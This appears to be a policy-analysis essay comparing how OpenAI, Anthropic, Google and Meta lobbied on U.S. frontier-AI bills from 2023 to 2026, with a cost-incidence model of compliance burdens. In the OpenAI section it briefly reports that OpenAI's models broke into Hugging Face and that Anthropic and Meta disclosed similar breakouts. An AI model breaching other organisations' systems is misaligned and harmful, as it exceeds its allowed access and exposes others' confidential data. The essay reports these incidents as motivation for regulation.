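A company gives up very little by supporting regulation in general terms in testimony. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. OpenAI had no licensing bill to comply with, and the proposal earned it goodwill. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, also wrote that independent experts should validate the company's approach to safety.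 That statement did not commit OpenAI to a particular evaluator, to a schedule or to publishing the results.

A company takes a greater risk when it sends a letter on a pending bill, because the letter ties it to a dated text, gives critics something to check and can anger lawmakers or other companies. Conditional support is harder to interpret because the company can still decline to support the bill. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic committed to supporting the bill only if legislators made every change it proposed.

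Spending is even better evidence of how much a company cares. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, a lot for one state bill. But an analyst has to match the spending with a letter or a draft to learn anything about a particular clause, and even a large sum may be a small sacrifice for a large company.

The burden of complying with a bill matters as well. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Transformer reported that most frontier companies other than Meta had also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires safety frameworks and model documentation, though not full publication. SB 53 therefore gave Anthropic few new duties. The harder part of endorsing it was breaking with the trade associations, so the endorsement is good evidence of Anthropic's independence and weaker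 evidence that it is willing to accept burdens.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table compares each company's position with the main alternatives at the time. A dash means that evidence is missing, not that the company was neutral.

| Date and question | Likely alternatives | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023: federal licensing, no bill | No law | For licences and a new agency | For testing the most powerful models | For using existing agencies | — |
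| June–Aug. 2024: SB 1047 | Veto, with little prospect of a federal law | Opposed | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed |
| May–July 2025: ten-year federal ban on state AI rules | States keep legislating | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Opposed the ban | Lobbyists reportedly sought it | Lobbyists reportedly sought it |
| July–Sept. 2025: SB 53 | No law, or a stricter bill later | No support before signing; wanted federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | Supported | Trade association opposed it unless amended | Trade association opposed it unless amended |
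| June–Dec. 2025: RAISE | The stricter June text, or a veto | Wanted it to match SB 53, then backed the result | No official position on the June text, then welcomed the result | Trade association sought a veto | Trade association sought a veto |
| April–July 2026: Illinois | Stricter laws elsewhere | Backed the liability bill SB 3444 and the audit law SB 315 | — | — | — |
| July–Dec. 2026: Massachusetts evaluators | An Illinois-style law, a federal law or nothing | Opposed | Supported | Opposed | — |
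| June–Dec. 2026: federal preemption | More state laws | Wants a national standard | Only with a federal law as strong as its own framework | — | — |

The companies already disagreed in 2023. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reports that in comments to the Commerce Department that June, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a national agency that would license developers, while Google preferred existing regulators, guided by the federal standards institute, to a "Department of A.I." In July, Amodei told senators that the government should fund testing of the most powerful models, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

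The moratorium row rests partly on different kinds of evidence. Amodei argued against the ban under his own name in The New York Times, while the Financial Times cited unnamed sources in reporting that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging senators to pass it. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, so no company had to operate under it.

### When someone else's position counts as the company's

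Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed SB 53 unless amended, and to NetChoice, which asked Hochul to veto RAISE. A researcher can attribute an association's position to a member if the member repeats that position in its own name, or if the member pays for the campaign and helps direct it. Membership alone shows only that the company could tolerate the position, since it could have dissented publicly.

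SB 1047 is the easier case because the companies also wrote for themselves. In a letter published by CCIA, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called the bill's identity checks on cloud customers "industry-killing". That letter isn't needed to show that Google and Meta objected, because Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, described letters from both companies to Wiener. On SB 53, neither company appears in the committee's lists and the association's letter is nearly all the evidence, so the table entries for Google and Meta are weak.

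An executive's personal donation should be attributed to the executive unless the company funded, directed or adopted it, but it can corroborate a position the company has stated separately. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules*, pointed out that OpenAI praised state lawmaking while super PACs backed by its president, Greg Brockman, and by Andreessen Horowitz spent heavily for a national framework that would override the states. OpenAI also says it wants a national standard, so Brockman's money supports the company's stated goal. This doesn't make OpenAI responsible for every advertisement the super PACs run.

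Employees' gifts need even more care. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reports that Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the evaluators. Massachusetts bars companies from giving to candidates and limits individuals to $1,000 a year per candidate, so the total probably represents dozens of gifts. Many employees may simply care about the subject. The gifts would look more like a company effort if they arrived within the same few days or went mainly to the six legislators whom Mendelsohn lists as negotiating the final text.

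### What each explanation predicts

If a company supports rules because it fears what AI could do, its support should grow as evidence of danger grows. It should back strict rules even when it faces no threat of stricter ones, and accept some that cost it more than they cost its rivals.

A company that wants regulation to protect it from competitors should care about how much a rule costs it relative to them. It should favour duties that it already meets and its competitors do not, resist exemptions for the firms it most wants to slow down, and change its positions when its business changes. A licensing requirement is the classic example, because an established company can absorb the cost of applying.

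A company that wants a lighter burden can be expected to oppose a bill while the likely alternative is no law, then back the mildest bill available once some law looks unavoidable. It should also favour the level of government likely to impose the fewest requirements on it.

These explanations are easiest to tell apart when a strict bill has no stricter alternative, because a company seeking only to reduce its burden has no reason to support the bill. Massachusetts came close to this situation in 2026. Its evaluation rule went further than any state law, and the House version of the package had no AI rules. Anthropic supported the rule, and OpenAI and Google opposed it.

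### OpenAI

OpenAI's clearest reversal concerns licensing. Fortune (2025) reported that, two years after proposing licences, Altman told a Senate committee that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. The Washington Post reported that he also called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". The choice was nearly the same both times, between approval before release and none, so the test requires a change in circumstances.

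Several things changed between Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and his reversal at the 2025 hearing. The 2025 hearing was about competition with China, Republicans now controlled the Senate, and OpenAI faced more competitors. Altman could have reversed his position sincerely if he thought Chinese dominance was the greater danger. But AI models had also become more capable since 2023, which on a simple version of the safety explanation should have made him more interested in checks before release. The 2023 proposal was probably cheap talk, at least in part. The moat explanation doesn't easily account for the reversal either, because licences would have been at least as useful to a market leader in 2025.

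From 2024 to mid-2026, OpenAI's record fits well with an effort to reduce its regulatory burden. It opposed SB 1047 and was not listed among SB 53's supporters. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments as compliance and to spare start-ups duplicative state rules, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and small teams often cannot. A company trying to use regulation to shut out start-ups would want the opposite, but OpenAI gave up nothing by making the request, since SB 53 already placed its main duties on larger companies.

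After SB 53 was signed, the alternative to it was a stricter law in some other state rather than no law, and OpenAI began to recommend California's approach. Taken together, its choices suggest that it prefers no state law most, the California and Illinois models next, and the Massachusetts evaluators least. These choices are consistent, and OpenAI could have made them without changing its mind about anything except what was likely to pass.

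OpenAI's positions on two Illinois bills are further evidence of the same preferences. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, which would have limited when people could sue developers over catastrophic harm. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection applied only if the company had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A company worried about catastrophe might accept the liability limit to get more disclosure, but the limit itself clearly reduces developers' burden. OpenAI also backed SB 315, which requires yearly audits that go beyond California's law. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that SB 315 passed with broad support, so OpenAI's backing probably changed its odds very little.

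In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connected the request to the company's failures. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the law had not required the company to disclose it. The Next Web reported that the change would require developers to monitor unreleased models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

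This reversal passes the consistency test, because the change in circumstances can be dated and OpenAI caused it. It also partly undoes a concession made the year before. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators had addressed opponents' concerns by, among other things, limiting some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. An earlier draft, without that limit, might have covered the break-in.

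OpenAI's request for an amendment is stronger evidence than testimony, since the duty would fall on OpenAI itself. The duty would also bind Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar breakouts, so a wish to shut out competitors is an unconvincing motive. OpenAI may still have been trying to reduce its regulatory burden, because a company can reasonably expect harsher rules after an incident like that. It also asked in the last days of the legislative session, when lawmakers had little time to agree, and did not say whether it would monitor its models anyway. If it asks for the same amendment when the legislature returns in 2027, and accepts broader wording, the safety explanation will be considerably more convincing.

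### Anthropic

Anthropic's positions became stricter over time. In July 2024 it asked legislators to change SB 1047, and most of the fifteen requests listed in the scorecard would have lightened the bill. A year later it supported SB 53, and in 2026 it backed the Massachusetts evaluators and, in principle, a government power to block dangerous models.

Anthropic had forecast part of this shift. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, it argued for flexible rules while safety science was young, but said that more prescriptive ones might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Legislators proposed the Massachusetts rule almost two years later. An explanation given before a reversal is much more credible than one given afterwards. It is less clear whether best practices are now better established, since Anthropic's own federal draft would stop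 the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators.

Anthropic's distrust of regulators with wide discretion has hardly changed. In 2024 it wanted to eliminate the proposed Frontier Model Division, warning that the agency might harm developers depending on its opinions or political agenda. The Division would have been a Californian agency under a Democratic governor, and the 2026 draft showed the same distrust of a federal department under a Republican president. Hashim attributes the draft to the government's recent targeting of the company, but that can't fully explain it, because the preference is at least two years older than the export controls.

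A desire to reduce its regulatory burden explains Anthropic's July 2024 letter better than it explains the company's position in Massachusetts. Anthropic could be trying to reduce that burden indirectly, by promoting a strict state rule to frighten Congress into passing a milder national one, but it would risk having to comply with the strict rule if it became law.

It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wanted an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 would affect large developers like itself while mostly exempting smaller ones, and it had asked for an agency that could only raise the thresholds, so neither position would hamper start-ups. But it also observed that some companies had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs, and it called its own policy a reasonable burden after applying it to two product launches. A duty to have such a policy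 would have been a greater burden for those competitors than for Anthropic. Anthropic's early adoption of a policy also fits the safety explanation, because a company that feared catastrophe would be the most likely to adopt one early and want others to follow.

A case in which Anthropic backed a safety rule that clearly cost it more than its rivals would settle the matter, but the record has none. Anthropic's campaigning doesn't settle it either. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that Senator Finegold, sponsor of the Massachusetts AI chapter, appeared at an Axios event with Anthropic's name on the backdrop and said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Anthropic has made that argument since 2024. Finegold had sponsored the chapter months before the event, so his appearance is evidence of an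 alliance but not of how it began.

### Google and Meta

Google has been the most consistent of the four. It opposed a new agency in 2023, SB 1047 in 2024 and the Massachusetts evaluators in 2026, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to support federal legislation against a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI. Google may believe that existing regulators know their industries best, or it may want fewer rules, and either motive would explain these positions. Its opposition to the agency that would have issued licences is evidence against the idea that it wanted regulation to keep out competitors, because few companies could have afforded a licence more easily.

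*Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) described Meta's June 2024 letter to California officials as the company's first intervention on state AI regulation. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, argued that the bill would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent and discourage them from releasing open models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also objected to requiring developers to meet standards that did not yet exist.

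Meta's business explains much of this. It published the weights of its Llama models, and once weights are public, a company can't withdraw the model or supervise everyone who modifies it. Liability for later misuse would therefore have cost Meta more than rivals that kept their weights private. Sherman's warning that the market might shrink to a handful of models was an accusation that the bill would protect other companies from competition. Researchers can test this explanation. If Meta keeps its strongest models closed, its objection to such liability should soften. If the objection doesn't soften, the open-source argument probably hid a more general dislike of the burden.

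When a company's public letter says little about a provision, that is weak evidence that the company accepts it. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (Local News Matters, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 that said little about its whistleblower protections. The private lobbying over SB 53's whistleblower rules the next year may not have involved these three companies, but it shows that companies can press an unpopular objection without putting it in a public letter.

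Meta's spending in 2025 is better evidence of its preferences than its lack of a letter on SB 53. In August it launched a super PAC for California, and Transformer described the aim of both that PAC and Leading the Future as discouraging AI regulation. Meta had also declined to sign the European code, so SB 53 would have changed its legal duties more than those of the companies that had signed. Its position on the Massachusetts bill is unclear. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* named two opponents, neither of them Meta.

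### State law or federal law

All four companies have said at some point that AI safety needs national rules. The preference is reasonable, since frontier models cross state lines and federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons. It is also convenient for a company that wants to avoid rules and doubts Congress will act. A researcher can tell these motives apart by comparing a company's positions on the same duty in state and federal bills. A company that opposes a duty in a state but supports it in Congress probably cares about the venue, while one that opposes it in both was using the venue as an excuse.

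In 2025 OpenAI looked bad on this test. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, wrote on X that it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and that he suspected its real aim was to reduce the number of bills. That criticism is now partly out of date. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called for federal law to require independent audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protections. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a productive step forward. He also praised what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until they have created a national standard. Nathan Calvin, who works for a sponsor of SB 53, thought this looked like ordinary federalism.

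Lehane published his article on 15 July 2026, a day before the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee released its AI chapter. He warned states against going beyond the shared model and said that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. OpenAI therefore stated its objection before the chapter was public, so it is less likely to have invented the principle to defeat the bill, unless it had seen an earlier draft.

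However, the principle fits the Massachusetts rule badly, because developers would hire private evaluators and the state would not need its own technical staff to examine the models. OpenAI also gave Ryan a different reason, that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers feared. The state could not use the findings to halt development, so any delay would have to come from the review work or from public reaction to the reviews. OpenAI would have to show how long that delay would be.

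The FRONTIER Act can help show whether OpenAI objected in Massachusetts to the burden of the duty or to a state imposing it, which the Massachusetts dispute alone can't settle. The act would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, a broadly similar duty at the level of government OpenAI prefers. Lehane praised an earlier draft, but he wrote eight days before the bill was introduced, so his praise doesn't settle the question either. If OpenAI supports the evaluator requirement in FRONTIER, its objection in Massachusetts was probably to state regulation. If it asks for the requirement to be removed, that would suggest it objected to the burden.

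The same comparison is less favorable to Anthropic than its state record is. The company asked for stronger rules on outside evaluation from a state than from Congress, since its federal draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

### Defences against the charge of inconsistency

A company may defend a change in its position by pointing to new evidence about risk. This defence is good when the evidence is public, recent and connected to the duty in question, as the Hugging Face break-in was to monitoring unreleased models. It is poor when the position moves against the evidence, as when Altman, between 2023 and 2025, became less willing to accept approval before release while models became more capable.

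A company may also say, often correctly, that the bills differed in detail. SB 1047 would have created liability for catastrophes and required a full shutdown capability, and SB 53 did neither, so a company could reject one and accept the other without contradiction. But this explains a company's change of position only if it objected at the time to the details that changed. Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers and its 72-hour reporting deadline, and SB 53 has neither. It could not cite the removal of liability, because it had called liability the core of its own proposal. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI mentioned neither liability nor the shutdown capability. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, an argument that applies equally to SB 53. Its later support for state laws therefore needs another explanation, and one is that the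 alternative to state legislation had changed.

Finally, a weak bill can be the best one on offer. The organisations that sponsored SB 1047 turned to the much milder SB 53 after Newsom's veto had shown them what would happen to a strong bill, so their sponsorship of SB 53 does not show that they prefer mild laws. The same reasoning applies to Representative Trahan. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) described how she had to answer Democrats and advocacy groups who thought her bill with Obernolte would not rein in AI companies. With a Republican majority in Congress, her realistic choice may have been that bill or none.

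Companies and safety groups can both defend accepting a weak bill by saying that nothing better could pass. Anyone who accepts one only for that reason should ask for more when the odds improve. OpenAI's request of August 2026 meets that standard on one narrow point, and Anthropic's support for Massachusetts meets it on a larger one.

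## Who bears the cost of a provision and who gains

A researcher can learn something about a provision by estimating what it would cost each kind of company, even without letters, leaked drafts or lobbying reports. Economists call the way a cost falls on different parties its incidence. Four kinds of company matter in frontier AI bills: incumbent developers with large sales, smaller challengers, open-weight developers (which publish their models' weights for anyone to download), and businesses that only use other companies' models.

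Knowing who bears the cost of a provision and who gains can weaken an explanation for it, but can't identify who wrote it. If a provision costs incumbents more than challengers, it probably doesn't protect incumbents from competition, whoever wrote it.

### Fixed costs, variable costs and the moat condition

A fixed cost, such as writing a safety framework or hiring a yearly auditor, stays the same however much a company sells. A variable cost grows with sales or use, as the cost of monitoring customers' conversations does.

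Suppose a rule costs *F* dollars a year in fixed work and *v* for every dollar of revenue. Company *i* has revenue *R*ᵢ and already does a share *s*ᵢ of the fixed work voluntarily. The new burden, as a share of its revenue, is:

*b*ᵢ = *F*(1 − *s*ᵢ) / *R*ᵢ + *v*

The rule can protect the incumbent from competition only if it raises rivals' costs by more than the incumbent's, which here means *b* must be larger for the rivals. That can happen even when every company pays the same dollar amount, because a small company spreads it over fewer sales.

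A head start on compliance has the same effect as size. Alex Bores argued that most AI companies would have to change little under the RAISE Act because they already did much of what it required. The act would therefore cost a company with a safety framework less than a newcomer without one. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would have developers include widely accepted industry practices in their frameworks, and the largest developers wrote many of those practices.

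Even when the condition is met, the theory of raising rivals' costs implies that the incumbent profits only if the business it wins from weakened rivals is worth more than its own compliance bill. A purely fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it need not raise prices straight away. It helps an incumbent mainly by discouraging new companies from entering or by using up money they would have spent on research.

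### What compliance might cost

Published cost estimates are scarce and rough. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's expenses, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, but not the developers'.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). Three business associations, including TechNet, told the department that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer, but her firm doesn't train frontier models.

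Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that complying with the Commerce rule would take in its first year. Their estimates were 280, 1,140 and 380 hours, respectively. He later repeated the exercise for the RAISE Act while it was still in committee (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Those estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

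These are the only published figures for a frontier AI law, but they deserve little weight because the chatbots had no access to any developer's accounts. The range shows only how much their estimates differed. Rinehart called his own earlier estimates "heroic". Official figures can be poor too, and he cites a 2018 review in which federal auditors found that one agency had overestimated a paperwork burden by more than 12 million hours.

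Converting hours into dollars adds uncertainty because the result depends on the wage assumed. At the blended wage of $56.40 an hour that California's economists used for privacy compliance work, the top RAISE estimate comes to about $158,000. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart found for contract engineers, it comes to $1.1 million. Neither figure includes the computing power and research staff that serious safety tests require.

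### One rule, three companies

This example assumes that a rule costs every company it covers $5 million a year. That is more than four times the highest cost estimate based on Rinehart's hours, which leaves room for some testing costs. The example also assumes that the whole cost is fixed and that no company has already done any of the work.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
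|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $50 billion | 0.01% | $5 million |
| Just above the threshold | $510 million | 0.98% | $5 million |
| Just below the threshold | $490 million | 1.02% | $0 |

With no threshold, the rule costs the two smaller companies about 100 times as large a share of revenue as it costs the incumbent, so it meets the moat condition. With the threshold, the $490 million company pays nothing and gains an advantage over both of the others. The $510 million company is worst off because it competes with an incumbent for which the cost is negligible and an exempt rival of similar size.

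The ratio of roughly 100 to 1 stays the same whatever the rule costs, but its importance depends on the amount. If the rule cost $158,000 a year, the $510 million company would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue, too little for any investor to care about. If it cost $50 million, the company would pay almost 10 percent.

Revenue is an imperfect yardstick for young AI companies because many of them live on investors' money, so it also helps to compare a provision's cost with what they spend on training. For a model above SB 1047's $100 million cutoff, $5 million would be less than 5 percent of the training cost. The price of computing power keeps far more companies out of the market than the price of a safety plan.

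The threshold also gives companies near it a small incentive not to grow. If the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it needs $25 million of extra revenue to recover the $5 million. It would therefore make more profit with $500 million in sales than with $510 million. A slow-growing business might hold back for that reason, but a developer whose sales double every year would pass $525 million within a month.

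### What a threshold measures

Different yardsticks make different challengers pay. In the table, the heaviest duties are those that only the top group of companies must meet.

| Rule | Test for the heaviest duties | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | Makers of cheap but capable models |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
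| FRONTIER Act, top tier | 10²⁶ operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | All but a handful of companies |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (proposed) | $5 million spent on computing for one model and $100 million for all models in a year | Laboratories with small budgets |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Few leading developers |

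One practical advantage of computing power as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 directed the attorney general to consider this when updating the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Outsiders find computing power harder to check. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS reported that only three models had passed 10²⁶ operations by May 2026, and inferred that SB 53 would cover two companies, OpenAI and xAI. Brookings put the number at five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The smaller count probably misses some models because developers seldom publish their computing totals. Anthropic, which is not in that count, expected to be covered by SB 1047, which used the same computing threshold.

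Revenue is easier to verify, but it may have nothing to do with AI. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Meta's advertising income therefore puts it over the revenue threshold, however little it earns from models. An independent open-weight developer that gives its models away could stay below the threshold for years. The revenue test exempts the open-weight companies with the least money, while a test based only on training cost would cover any that trained a large model.

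Michigan's two-part test seems aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of only $6 million. CSIS suggests that counting a year's spending would include the many experiments behind the final training run. It would also exempt a university that spent $6 million on one model and nothing else.

Under the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, the $490 million company and the $510 million company in the worked example have the same duties if each has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, because the tier's revenue line is only $50 million. This removes the advantage of staying just below $500 million. A start-up that had raised $3 billion but earned only $40 million in three years would still fall outside the tier.

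For the same duties, the federal timetable in FRONTIER is also harder on a growing challenger than the one in SB 53. SB 53 applies based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in March has until January to prepare. Under FRONTIER, each company's status is determined on the first day of every month. Once the act has been in force for a year, a newly large developer has 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor.

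Raising a threshold is the clearest example of a change that reduces burdens without protecting large developers from competition. When California legislators raised the SB 53 threshold from $100 million to $500 million, they relieved smaller developers and left the largest with the full burden. Anthropic praised the new threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for protection from start-ups, since the lower threshold would have protected it more. The three associations that wanted smaller developers covered were asking for something closer to such protection, though they may sincerely have believed that small developers are dangerous too.

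### Evaluators, liability, licences and preemption

An outside evaluation is mostly a fixed cost for each model, because a dangerous model takes as long to test whether it has a million users or a billion. At an assumed $1 million each, the roughly three evaluations a year under the Massachusetts rule would cost 0.006 percent of the incumbent's revenue and 0.6 percent of the $510 million company's. If the rule covers both, it meets the moat condition. FRONTIER avoids this by requiring licensed evaluators only for the top tier, so the costliest duty falls on the companies best able to pay. California legislators went further by deleting the audits from SB 53, a burden-reducing change that saved the smallest covered companies the largest share of their revenue.

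Liability for harm behaves more like a variable cost, because a model with more users has more chances to cause harm, so expected damages grow with sales. The largest companies can also lose the most in court, since a developer with $300 million in assets can't pay a $1 billion judgment. Ordinary liability therefore tends to burden incumbents more. Open-weight developers are the exception, because other people's use of their models can create liability without bringing in revenue.

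A liability shield reverses this. An early version of California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have protected models certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The body had to certify that developers exercised "heightened care", the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Suppose that certification costs $2 million a year and the shield removes expected damages worth 0.1 percent of revenue. The $50 billion company saves $50 million in damages and nets $48 million. The $510 million company saves only $510,000, so it is better off without the certificate and remains exposed to lawsuits.

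The shield in the early version of SB 813 would reduce the burden on incumbents and make it harder for smaller companies to compete with them. This analysis applies only to that version. Legislators later rewrote SB 813 as a bill on independent verification organisations, which passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*).

Licensing developers, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, would impose both an application fee and a wait. The wait is the more serious burden because, during a three-month review, an incumbent could keep selling its existing model while a challenger with its first product would earn nothing. No enacted state law requires a developer to get a licence. FRONTIER would license evaluators instead, so developers would bear the cost through evaluators' prices, which could rise if the Commerce Department approved only a few evaluators.

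Preemption removes the cost of meeting several states' rules at once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California, requires developers to register, and lets its regulators write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the result as another unique state standard. If a second state's rules add $1 million a year, preemption saves every covered company that sum, which is a much larger share of revenue for the $510 million company than for the incumbent. Preemption alone therefore reduces burdens and does not shield incumbents from smaller competitors.

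The federal bill would pair preemption with new duties, however. A start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years escapes the heaviest duties in California and New York. Under FRONTIER it would count as a large developer and have to hire an auditor every year, among other duties. Even with state laws preempted, it would have more work than before. The incumbent would also take on new duties, including the use of a licensed evaluator, but it would no longer have to follow the state laws that now apply to it or face the risk of stricter ones. The package is therefore more likely to protect incumbents from competition than either SB 53 or the preemption clause alone, though the evaluator requirement would work against that effect.

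Businesses that only use models pay very little under any of these rules. If the incumbent passed its full $5 million on to customers, a business spending $100,000 a year on its models would pay $10 more. These businesses are more likely to face extra paperwork. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, advised employers to start asking suppliers whether they follow SB 53-style frameworks. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, said companies that use AI for credit decisions and fraud prevention would be affected downstream. Some of these customers would also gain, because published safety reports make suppliers easier to compare.

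### Do AI safety rules protect incumbents?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast AI executives as Yandle's bootleggers, arguing that they would profit if the government approved a small cartel of suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, so it would gain if legislators believed him, but he could still be right about the mechanism. The worked example shows how it could operate.

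Rinehart warned that compliance costs could fall disproportionately on smaller innovators. A 2025 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged state and local governments to show more restraint, arguing that regulation reduces innovation. The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* argued that the New York bill would be far more onerous than any framework elsewhere and would deter open-source work in the state. The alliance represents more than 190 organisations, large and small, and was launched by IBM and Meta, so its campaign does not reflect only small developers' concerns.

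Defenders reply that current laws exempt the companies these critics worry about. Even the June 2025 version of RAISE left out universities, companies that only adapt existing models and start-ups below its training-cost threshold, according to the National Law Review. Representative Scott Franklin similarly defended FRONTIER, telling Ripon Advance that it focuses on a handful of companies.

The exemption answers only the simplest form of the charge. Customers can extend a rule to firms below its threshold. If large employers follow Fisher Phillips' advice and ask every supplier for an SB 53-style framework, an exempt start-up may have to write one to win a contract. A challenger also loses its exemption just as it becomes large enough to threaten the leaders. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, as the move from California's $500 million to FRONTIER's $50 million suggests, although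 the two figures cover different periods and FRONTIER adds a spending test.

The burden on open-weight developers has to be assessed separately. FRONTIER requires developers to explain how they secure their weights only when those weights are "nonpublic", which saves an open-weight company some work. But under the bill, releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so a company that first sold access to a model and later published it might owe a second transparency report. That report would be a small burden compared with SB 1047's liability for later misuse.

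The opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the idea that the bill protected leading AI companies from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old, endorsed it, Legal Dive reported. The leaders might still have gained relative to start-ups while losing money overall, which would have given them reason to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it too, so both the incumbents and the investors in their potential rivals expected to lose.

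Supporters of the rules also give a reason why some companies should pay more than others. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an advocate of the act describes two competitors. Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, and later rounds get even shorter. The advocate argues that a common minimum standard would stop this cycle.

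Under the formula, that standard costs Company B more because Company A already does the work. If Company A is the incumbent, the standard meets the moat condition even though its purpose is safety. The calculation alone can't distinguish a safety motive from a motive to protect the incumbent. A researcher can check whether the duty goes beyond what the stated danger requires, as it would if it demanded a document format that only one company already uses.

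### Reading share prices

Investors also estimate what a law will cost, and a stock-market event study tries to recover their estimate. The researcher first measures how a company's shares normally move with the market, often over the trading days from 250 to 30 before the event, as in *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of index-eligibility rules. This gives a constant α and a sensitivity β for each company. The abnormal return on day *d* is the part of the actual return *r* that the market's return *r*ₘ doesn't explain:

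AR = *r* − α − β*r*ₘ

If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 0.5 percent, the shares should rise 0.6 percent. If they fall 1 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.6 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the event, and multiplying it by the company's market value gives the gain or loss in dollars.

The best evidence on AI regulation concerns Europe. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examines the days around the proposal of the EU AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns. The effect was stronger for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. These companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had less presence there.

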